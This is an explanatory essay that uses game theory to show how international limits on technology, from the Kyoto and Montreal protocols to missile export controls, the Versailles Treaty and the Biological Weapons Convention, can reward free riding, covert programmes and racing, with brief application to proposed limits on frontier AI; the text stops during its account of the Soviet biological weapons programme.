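# How International Limits on Technology Can Reward Staying Out, Cheating and Racing

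## What a limit on technology changes for the countries it binds

International limits on technology are agreements and government controls that restrict what countries may build, test, sell or use. Treaties have restricted warships, nuclear weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Export controls, which forbid the sale of a technology abroad or require a government's permission for it, restrict other countries without their consent. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for limits on frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time.

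A limit also changes how much countries and firms gain from each of their options, and it sometimes raises the reward for conduct it was meant to discourage. For instance, a country may do better by staying out or by hurrying to finish its work before the rules take effect. People disagree about how large these effects are and how often critics blame a treaty for things that would have happened anyway. The dispute is easier to follow with a little game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

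### Why rivals want limits

Racing is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of world output. If two rivals each add a hundred missiles, the balance of power between them stays roughly the same, but both have spent the money. In principle, they could have negotiated the settlement that the race would produce without racing. Coe and Vaynman therefore find arming even more puzzling than war, because war, unlike arming, is rare.

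Each rival would rather both held back than both raced, which makes an agreement possible. But each may like it even better if it can race while the other holds back.

### The two-country table

Two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, must each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | Sudland holds back | Sudland races |
|---|---|---|
| Norland holds back | Norland 3, Sudland 3 | Norland 0, Sudland 4 |
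| Norland races | Norland 4, Sudland 0 | Norland 2, Sudland 2 |

For each country, the best outcome is racing alone (4), followed by mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (2) and holding back alone (0). Any game with this order is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the credit for discovering the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation in 1950.

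If Sudland holds back, Norland earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Sudland races, Norland earns 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for Norland whatever Sudland does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. Sudland faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome in which neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either country could move from 3 to 4 by defecting, or breaking the agreed restraint. A signed promise does not help by itself because it does not change the numbers in the table.

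In some rivalries the weapon also endangers its builder, so racing alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. A country then does best to hold back if its rival does, so mutual restraint becomes a second equilibrium alongside mutual racing. The main obstacle to restraint in this case is a lack of trust. Researchers disagree about which version fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that governments value capability relative to a rival more than safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that view with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, then argues against it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that either pattern can hold, depending largely on how bad governments think a loss of control would be.

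### What changes when the game repeats

Countries rarely face each other only once. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another round. Norland announces that it will hold back for as long as Sudland does, and that after a single defection it will race forever. Sudland can earn 3 in every round by holding back, or 4 once and 2 in every round after that. Restraint pays if

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*),

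which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2. With a 90 percent chance of another round, restraint is worth 30 in total and defection 22. With a 20 percent chance, defection wins by 4.5 to 3.75. The same arithmetic works if *p* measures how much a government values next year's payoff compared with this year's, so an impatient government is harder to hold to a bargain.

An agreement can hold without a world government if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it and no outsider gains by joining. Fear of retaliation can keep parties from breaking it. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives an example from trade. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus fruit, to start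 in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, and the European tariffs never took effect.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium, as are many patterns that combine racing and restraint. Restraint is also harder to sustain when both countries know which round is the last. Both will race in that round because they have no future cooperation left to protect. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in experiments seldom behave this way until the last few rounds, which suggests that real players don't reason as the argument assumes. The argument is still a reason to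 be wary of agreements with a fixed end date.

Retaliation also has to come soon enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes a simple AI agreement between two blocs, whose stability depends on how much defecting first improves a bloc's chance of winning the race. If the other side detects the defection and can abandon the agreement at once, the head start is small. Slow detection gives the defector more rounds with a payoff of 4 before the punishment begins, which is why negotiators put weight on verification, or checking that other parties are keeping to the limits.

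The more an agreement requires, the stronger the threat of retaliation must be to enforce it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, calculated this for two countries that begin with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5 percent cut. No threat, even of permanent retaliation, can enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The figures come from an invented example, but the pattern should hold wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

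When a limit binds many countries, each also watches how well the others have complied overall. Kaplow tested this in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, using violations of the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and found that past violations affect whether other states comply. He does not expect the same effect in every area, because one government's mistreatment of its own citizens gives another government little reason to mistreat its own.

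### Who joins, who complies, and what changes

Barrett divides the question of whether a treaty works into three parts. The treaty has to get countries to join, get those that join to comply, and do both while requiring them to change their behaviour substantially. Countries that join are parties, bound by the treaty's terms, and the rest are outsiders.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, had trouble with participation, compliance and the depth of its cuts. The United States never joined. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target. Russia complied without effort because its limit was based on 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. The earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change had nearly every country as a party and perfect compliance, but it required no cuts. Improving a treaty in one of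 these respects can also weaken it in another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. Granting that credit increased participation but reduced the treaty's effect on emissions.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that a government decides whether to join an agreement at the beginning but decides every day whether to comply. Members can see when a country stays out and adjust to it, but a country that joins and then cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice. Compliance can therefore be harder to secure than membership.

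The answer to the third question doesn't show up in compliance figures. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) cites the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, although it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. The quotas saved almost no whales. By contrast, most drivers break speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule requiring reasonable speeds, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, although most of those drivers were from out of state.

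This bears on an old argument about whether the prisoner's dilemma describes treaties at all. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and considered deliberate cheating rare. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because governments can choose treaties that require little of them. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Neither side had much to gain by breaking such limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required far more,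 and Downs and colleagues report deliberate violations by several of its parties, including a Japanese cruiser 20 percent larger than announced.

That reply seems right but incomplete. High compliance is weak evidence that countries are little tempted to cheat, because the treaty may have required little of them. By the same reasoning, cheating is weak evidence that a treaty failed.

### Temptations an agreement finds and temptations it makes

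Some temptations existed before the agreement. Norland, for example, wanted the weapon before anyone proposed a limit, and still wants it. Other temptations exist, or are stronger, because of the agreement. We can tell the two kinds apart by comparing what countries did with what they would have done without the agreement. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) calls a law effective when it is a "but-for" cause of what a state does, meaning that the state would have acted differently without the law. Almost every agreement looks like a failure if conduct is compared with perfect compliance instead.

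An invented case shows how much the two comparisons can differ. Without a treaty, Norland and Sudland would each build 100 armed drones a year. A third country, Ostland, would build none, because a few dozen drones would be useless against hundreds. The three then sign a treaty that allows each of them 40 a year. Sudland builds 40. Norland builds 60 and hides the extra 20, and when inspectors find them, newspapers report that the treaty has led to cheating. Without the treaty, though, Norland would have built those 20 legally and another 40 as well.

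Meanwhile, Ostland sees that 30 drones would be a significant force against neighbours with 40 each, so it builds 30, which is within its limit. Those 30 are the only drones in this example that exist because of the treaty. The total is 130 a year, which is 70 fewer than with no treaty but 50 more than the treaty's drafters hoped for if they expected Ostland to keep building none.

In a third case, between these two, the agreement strengthens a temptation that already existed. The four payoffs are enough to identify this case. If Sudland is racing, Norland gains 2 by racing too (2 instead of 0). If a treaty persuades Sudland to hold back, Norland gains only 1 by racing (4 instead of 3), so it still wants to defect, but less than before. Now suppose that being the only country with the weapon brings a decisive advantage, worth 6 instead of 4. Norland then gains 3 by racing while Sudland holds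 back, so Sudland's restraint makes defection more tempting than it was in the open race. Both versions are prisoner's dilemmas.

An agreement can leave its parties worse off than they would be without one. In Harstad's model of climate treaties, a country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions more cheaply, so it gets a tighter limit in the next negotiation. Governments foresee this and invest less beforehand. If agreements are short and investment matters enough, the loss from lower investment can exceed the treaty's benefits.

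The test is weak because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend before then, though they call both methods crude. Using either method to judge the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals at the end of the Cold War means projecting forward the behaviour of a Soviet state that was about to disappear. Natural experiments like Montana's are better evidence, but they are rare.

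The test applies to eight effects:

- Free riding: an outsider enjoys the benefit of others' restraint without bearing its cost.
- Covert programmes: a party develops the limited technology in secret, where the others' restraint may make success worth more.
- Refusing inspection: a country keeps inspectors out because what they learn could weaken it, even if it is complying.
- Rushing: countries or firms hurry to finish before the limits take effect.
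- Substitution: effort moves from what the agreement limits to what it leaves free.
- Breakout: a country advances quickly past the limits to gain a lead before others can answer.
- Independent development: a country that export controls have cut off builds the technology for itself.
- Harm for payment: a producer creates or keeps up a harm in order to collect money for stopping it.

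## Why staying outside an agreement can pay

A country that stays outside an agreement can free ride, using the technology while still benefiting from the parties' restraint. For example, a country that went on making ozone-destroying chemicals would get the same protection from ultraviolet light as the countries that paid to phase them out. Outsiders can also profit by selling what the parties no longer sell, or by hosting work that the parties are not allowed to do at home.

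### How many countries join

A country can free ride on an agreement only if at least two others might go ahead without it, so there must be at least three countries. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of countries and worked out how many would sign a treaty if nobody could force them to.

In an example with ten identical countries, each country that holds back loses 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If none holds back, all get zero. A country that holds back alone gets 1 − 2.5, or −1.5, so no country will do it alone. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 − 2.5, or 7.5.

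In Barrett's model the countries first choose whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to hold back, picking whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider decides for itself. Outsiders never hold back, because doing so costs them 2.5 and returns only 1. The payoffs depend on how many countries hold back:

| Countries holding back | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns |
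|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | (none left) |

Signatories hold back only if they gain by it, which requires their number to be greater than *c*/*d*, where *c* is what a country gives up by holding back and *d* is the benefit that one country's restraint gives to each country. Here *c*/*d* is 2.5, so three signatories hold back, but two would not because they would lose by it.

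Membership also stops at three. A fourth country would earn 1.5 by joining, but it earns 3 by staying out. None of the three members leaves, because the other two would then stop holding back and every country would earn zero. The treaty is therefore self-enforcing, but it produces a total gain of only 22.5 out of a possible 75. Each of the seven outsiders earns 3 without holding back, six times as much as each member. Every country would prefer to be an outsider, and the model does not determine which three join.

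All ten countries could sign and threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone leaves, but the threat would not be credible. Carrying it out would cut the leaver's earnings from 7.5 to zero, but the other nine would also earn zero. If they kept the treaty going without the leaver, they would each earn 6.5 and the leaver would earn 9. Barrett argues that countries can always meet again and call off permanent retaliation, so he allows only punishments that the punishing countries would want to carry out. Under that condition, even endless repetition of this game can sustain full cooperation among no more than three countries.

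The model also implies that treaties are weakest when they would do the most good. If one country's restraint is worth only 0.27 to each country, nine signatories would lose by holding back but ten would gain, so all ten countries sign, and each earns just 0.2. If it is worth 2, full cooperation would give each country 17.5, but only two sign, because two are enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the benefits are large, the other countries stay out because they know a small group will hold back without them.

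Barrett got these results while assuming that every signatory keeps its promises. The habit of compliance that Chayes and Chayes describe therefore doesn't solve the problem, since under international law countries are expected to honour the treaties they sign but are free not to sign them.

In this simple version, outsiders act as they would have without a treaty, so free riding limits the treaty's benefits but adds no harm. That can change when each additional unit of an activity does more harm than the last, as with some kinds of pollution. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cuts by some countries then make cuts by the rest less urgent, so an outsider may pollute more than it did before.

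Real agreements are much larger than the theory predicts. International environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and more than three-quarters have over five, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Economists call this the "Paradox of International Agreements". One explanation is that large agreements often require little of their members. Barrett argues that governments can get everyone to sign by lowering what each must do, in which case countries free ride by making weak promises instead of staying out.

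Another explanation is that leaving can hurt a country more than the simple model assumes. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, the members choose how long their climate agreement will last. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping to bring it back soon. Governments invest less in clean energy when a new negotiation is close, so emissions stay higher, which harms the absent country too. Under some conditions, this harm is enough to hold a large group together. The figure of three is therefore not a forecast for real treaties. The more reliable finding is the reasoning behind it, that a country will stay in if leaving would provoke a response whose harm outweighs the benefit of leaving, and if the others would really respond that way.

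### Selling what members will not sell

Restraint by three members has some effect in the ten-country example, but it may achieve nothing if outsiders supply whatever the members give up. Economists call this leakage, and many American officials and analysts believe it happened with armed drones.

The United States and six other countries set up the voluntary Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its partners, now 35, apply common guidelines to their exports of missiles and related technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the strictest rules cover "Category I" systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Partners should apply a strong presumption against exporting these systems and may export them only on rare occasions. The rules include drones because people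 in 1987 expected them to become another way to deliver weapons of mass destruction, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. Large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper later fell into the same category.

China sells armed drones and is not an MTCR partner, although it agreed in 1992 to adhere to the guidelines. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, while the United States exported to just one. American policy nonetheless reflected a belief that other countries, especially those that abuse human rights, could not get armed drones if the United States refused to sell them, researchers wrote in Good Authority.

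The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms transfers, found a similar pattern. China exported 10 combat drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18, according to institute figures published in The National Interest. The buyers included Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2023 ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that by the institute's count China had exported about 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, while the United States had exported 12, all to France and the United Kingdom.

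The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2017) concluded that restricting American sales "perversely promotes sales from other nations". This must be partly right, since buyers who wanted American Reaper drones and could not get them did turn to other suppliers. But the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) explains less of the pattern of sales than this conclusion suggests.

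For one thing, the country that has gained most is an MTCR partner. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. Turkey joined the MTCR in 1997, as Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, noted in its summary of a Reuters report. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, is lighter and has a shorter range than the Reaper, so looser rules apply to it. Turkey did well by building below the threshold, and it could do that without staying outside. Its lead has lasted: Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021. (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, the class that includes the Reaper and the TB2.)

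American sales also stayed low after Washington relaxed its reading of the rules. In July 2020 the first Trump administration began treating Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which is less restricted. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. It attributes Turkey's success partly to quick delivery and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Perhaps the change came too late, after buyers had settled on other suppliers. But American law requires officials to consider whether an arms export would feed an arms race or regional instability, so Washington might have refused some of these buyers even without the MTCR.

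Demand also mattered. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found in *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), which covers 1994 to 2019, that a country's type of government and the security threats it faced both helped to explain whether it sought armed drones.

China probably sold some drones because the United States would not, but nobody knows how many. Those sales did not necessarily increase the number of drones in the world. If Saudi Arabia buys a Chinese drone instead of an American one, the total is unchanged. American restraint has not kept Saudi Arabia from getting a drone, and the United States has lost the business and whatever influence came with it.

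Losses like these give members a reason to loosen their own rules. The 2020 change followed years of lobbying by American weapons manufacturers, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020). In January 2025 President Joe Biden eased the policy further for partners with strong export controls, the Arms Control Association reported. That September the second Trump administration went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters also reported that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

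The United States made these changes alone and never left the MTCR. An arrangement can therefore lose much of its force even if no member leaves. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the MTCR helped China enter the drone market and that loosening it will probably put more drones on sale. If so, outsiders' sales can eventually lead to more weapons by prompting members to loosen their limits, even if the original limits did not add any.

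### Hosting what members may not do at home

An outsider can also sell a party the use of its territory. The best-known case is the Soviet Union's help to Germany after the First World War. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men with no tanks or aircraft, as HistoryNet recounts, and Allied inspectors worked inside the country to enforce the limits. The Soviet government had not signed the treaty, so it had no duty to uphold it.

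On 11 August 1922 the German and Soviet armies signed an agreement that let Germany set up military bases on Soviet soil. Feldgrau's *German Military in the Soviet Union 1918-1933* describes joint work on tanks, aircraft and chemical weapons. The Germans used the bases mainly to develop equipment, train in tactics and assess personnel in the fields that Versailles had closed to them. In return, according to Fokker History's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school*, Germany helped train the new Red Army and build up a Russian arms industry.

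This benefit differs from free riding because the Soviet Union gained little from German disarmament itself. It gained because it could offer Germany a place to rearm in secret, which Germany could no longer find at home. The treaty did not create Germany's wish to rearm, but without the disarmament clauses the German army would have had no need to put a flying school in Lipetsk, some 400 kilometres from Moscow. In general, the stricter the limits and the closer the inspection at home, the more a party should be willing to offer a host.

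Versailles is a poor guide to agreements that countries join by choice, however, because the victors imposed it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, conclude from four cases of cheating that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. Germany had a new democratic government after 1918, but the Allies had not invaded the country, much of its military leadership remained in place, and a large part of the population refused to accept that it had lost. The government never regarded the treaty as legitimate, and by 1927 Britain and France had tired of enforcing it. By contrast, West Germany readily accepted disarmament after 1945, following total defeat and occupation.

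A government that signs an agreement willingly has less reason to look for a host outside it. But the agreement binds companies and individuals who may disagree with it, and they can move. AI researchers who opposed a pause, for example, might move to a state that hasn't joined.

### Making outsiders pay

The usual reply is that an agreement can penalize countries that stay out. In the ten-country example, a member that leaves the full treaty moves from 7.5 to 9, so any penalty above 1.5 keeps all ten in. The same penalty would bring a fourth country into a treaty with three members, because that country also gives up 1.5 by joining. The gain from staying out is the same at every size of treaty, because a country always loses 2.5 by restraining itself and gets a benefit of 1 from its own restraint.

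The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, contains such a penalty. Its parties agreed to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. Within three years of the protocol taking effect, they were also to list products containing the chemicals, and parties that did not object to the list would then have a year to ban imports of those products from outsiders. The text published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, makes an exception for an outsider that meets the protocol's limits and submits data to show it, so a country can escape the penalty without joining. The parties later added new chemicals, and under the amended text a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical, even if it has joined the protocol.

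By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD, and nearly every country eventually joined. Trade pressure also worked on Russia, which had already joined. Barrett reports that when Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties only had to hint that they would restrict its trade. As of 2000, the parties had never had to ban products made with the chemicals. We would expect this if the threat was effective, since countries that believe a threat will join before anyone has to carry it out.

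The effect of a trade ban depends on how many countries take part. Suppose that each member's ban causes an outsider a loss of 0.3 and does not harm the members. Three members impose a loss of only 0.9, which is less than the 1.5 a country saves by staying out, so a fourth does not join. Six members impose a loss of 1.8, so a seventh joins, which raises the loss for the remaining three, and they join too. Below the size at which the loss exceeds the saving, the treaty shrinks back to three members, and above it the treaty grows to ten. Such a treaty therefore needs a large enough group of founders, or a few founders whose markets matter a great deal.

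Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, and trade bans usually hurt both sides. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable mainly because of leakage. The parties feared that factories would move to countries outside the agreement and export from there, so a ban on imports protected their own efforts. Brack reports that the protocol's negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more. Some said they had mainly wanted to get countries to join, while others considered this a side effect of keeping industry from moving.

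Montreal was an easier case than most. Barrett estimates that banning the chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. Poorer countries were harder to bring in, and for them the protocol combined the trade penalty with payments to cover their costs, which also made the threat fairer. (Payments can create bad incentives of their own, as with the credits that some factories earned for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas.) The protocol's success therefore shows that trade measures can bring the remaining countries into a treaty that most large countries already want, but it is weaker evidence that such measures could hold together a treaty that those large countries would rather escape.

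Barrett also doubts that the method would transfer to climate change. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so the penalties would have to cover almost all trade, and officials would have to estimate the emissions from making each product. Even the narrower Montreal measures may conflict with world trade rules against discrimination, although as of 2000 no country had complained. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) nevertheless recommends the method for a treaty on plastic pollution and cites earlier agreements on endangered species and hazardous waste as further precedents.

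A ban by MTCR partners on buying Chinese drones would have cost China little, because most of its customers were outside the MTCR. To hurt an arms exporter like that, members would have to restrict trade in other goods, at a higher cost to themselves.

### When penalties keep countries away

Penalties for staying out make countries more willing to join. Penalties for cheating after joining can have the opposite effect.

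Barrett argues that treaties must deter countries from both staying out and cheating, but that once a treaty can deter them from staying out, it needs nothing extra to deter cheating. The worst thing a party can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a punishment that stops countries from leaving also stops them from cheating. But a heavy fine for cheating achieves little if leaving carries no penalty, because a party can usually withdraw after giving notice. The Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for outsiders, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

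Barrett's argument assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. If a party can cheat in secret, it may escape punishment, so fines have to be larger to make up for the cheats who are never caught. Larger fines also worry honest governments, because inspectors make mistakes and a government that means to comply may later find that it can't.

The ten-country example can show how narrow the range of workable fines may be. Suppose all ten have joined and outsiders face a penalty of 2, so a country that leaves earns 7. Inspectors catch half of all cheats but wrongly convict an honest member 10 percent of the time. Members pay fines out of a deposit, so nobody can avoid one by leaving. With a fine of *F*, an honest member expects to earn 7.5 − 0.1*F*, and a secret cheat expects 9 − 0.5*F*. Honesty therefore pays better than cheating if *F* is above 3.75. However, *F* must also be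 below 5, because honest members would otherwise expect to earn no more than the 7 they could get by leaving.

A higher penalty for outsiders or fewer wrongful convictions would raise the upper limit on workable fines. If inspectors convicted only 5 percent of honest members, fines from about 3.4 to 10 would work. Better detection would reduce the lower limit. If inspectors caught 80 percent of cheats and still wrongly convicted 10 percent of honest members, a fine of 2.2 would be enough.

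## Why a ban can make a secret programme more valuable

The fines in that example worked because the gain from cheating stayed the same. But a covert programme may be worth little while everyone has the technology and a great deal once everyone else has given it up.

### How likely detection has to be

Game theorists study secret cheating with inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes these as models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping to agreed rules that it may have an interest in breaking.

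In the simplest version, Norland has signed a treaty that bans a weapon and must decide whether to build it anyway. If Norland complies, it gets zero. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains *g*. If inspectors catch it, it loses *l*. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*.

Norland complies if this is less than zero, which requires

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *l*).

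Suppose Norland would lose 6 if it were caught cheating. While Sudland still has the weapon, a hidden stock adds little to Norland's strength, so *g*, the gain from cheating undetected, is only 1, and a detection chance above 1/7, or about 14 percent, is enough to deter Norland. Then Sudland destroys its weapons, as the treaty requires. Norland could now be the only country with the weapon, so *g* rises to 6 and the detection chance has to exceed 50 percent. Inspectors who catch 30 percent of cheats would have deterred Norland before Sudland disarmed, but not afterwards.

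The loss matters as much as the gain:

| Loss if caught | Detection needed when *g* = 1 | Detection needed when *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86% |
| 6 | 14% | 50% |
| 18 | 5% | 25% |

In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), Lippitz and Strait worked through a fuller version at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, when American and Soviet negotiators were discussing short-notice visits to suspected missile sites. They note that the value of extra weapons to one side depends on how many the other side has. They also allow for false accusations. If inspectors wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest countries, and an accused country loses 6 whether or not it cheated, the threshold rises from 50 to 55 percent.

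Inspections can deter cheating even if they seldom find anything, because they make cheating more expensive to hide. A country that cheats may have to scatter its factories over a wide area, for example. If hiding costs Norland 2 whether or not inspectors catch it, the threshold falls from 50 percent to 33 percent. But Lippitz and Strait also describe how inspections could backfire. If governments will no longer act on satellite evidence until inspectors confirm it on the ground, a country that clears out the site before the visit escapes an accusation it would have faced without inspections.

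Wittman (2014), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derives the odd result that better verification technology gets used less. One reason is that more reliable inspections can deter cheating with fewer visits. If deterrence requires a 50 percent chance of detection, inspectors must go at every opportunity when an inspection catches cheating only half the time, but at only half of those opportunities when it always catches cheating.

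These thresholds are lower than many people would expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models secret advances in AI, finds that a detection chance of about 32 percent would be enough to deter them. But a country that went ahead anyway would escape detection about 68 percent of the time, so the threshold protects only against governments that weigh gains and losses as the model assumes.

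Detection must also come soon enough, as in the repeated game. A 4 percent chance of detection each year adds up to a 52 percent chance only after 18 years. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives the example of a country that diverts nuclear material a little at a time and gets its largest reward when it has enough for a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the aim of nuclear inspections as deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

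### When a rival's disarmament lowers the temptation

Some governments want a weapon only because a rival has it. For them, the rival's disarmament reduces the gain from cheating.

Suppose the weapon is worth 3 to Norland if Sudland has secretly kept its own, because it deters an attack. If Sudland has disarmed, the weapon is only an expense and a danger, worth −1. If Norland is certain that Sudland has disarmed, it complies without any inspections. If it thinks there is an even chance that Sudland is cheating, the expected gain from building the weapon is 1, and the chance of detection must exceed 14 percent to deter it. If it is 90 percent sure that Sudland is cheating, the expected gain is 2.6 and the threshold rises to 30 percent. Inspections in Sudland would therefore help by reassuring Norland, even if nobody inspected Norland.

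A government deciding how closely to watch a treaty partner may not know which kind of partner it has. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides partners into "violators", "compliers" and "deterrables", and works out when it is better not to verify at all. In the example above, Norland changes from a complier to a deterrable when it stops trusting Sudland.

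However, a weapon cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it, which matters for the Soviet case. A government that wants the weapon only for deterrence would do better to withdraw from the treaty and arm openly, unless it also wants to keep its rival inside the treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran by far the largest known covert programme under an arms control treaty. It had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the effort was stagnating by the late 1960s. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unimportant. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist from the programme, later claimed that the military command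 had considered closing it.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme without waiting for a treaty. The United States had destroyed its stocks by mid-1971, according to a presentation on the Soviet programme from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet Union opposed the idea of a treaty at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text, removing the British draft's verification provisions and limits on research.

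Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A party that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders had already approved a new programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the secret decree to 1971 and a second decree, which created Biopreparat, to 1973. Biopreparat was a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work. Smithson estimates that the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, similarly counts 52 Biopreparat sites with at least 50,000 people at their height, and another 15,000 at military institutes.

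Biopreparat presented itself as a maker of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but Davis puts civilian work at no more than about 15 percent of activity at any site. CISSM describes several layers of deception. The authorities told local people that an institute was civilian, and many of its staff that they were working on defence against biological attack. Only a few learned the real purpose. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 employees had the clearance to know it.

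The West had one strong hint in 1979, when an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk caused an outbreak of anthrax in and around the city. The United States protested repeatedly, and Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were damaging the convention. Davis recalls that a senior British official was still calling the biological threat "nebulous" that year.

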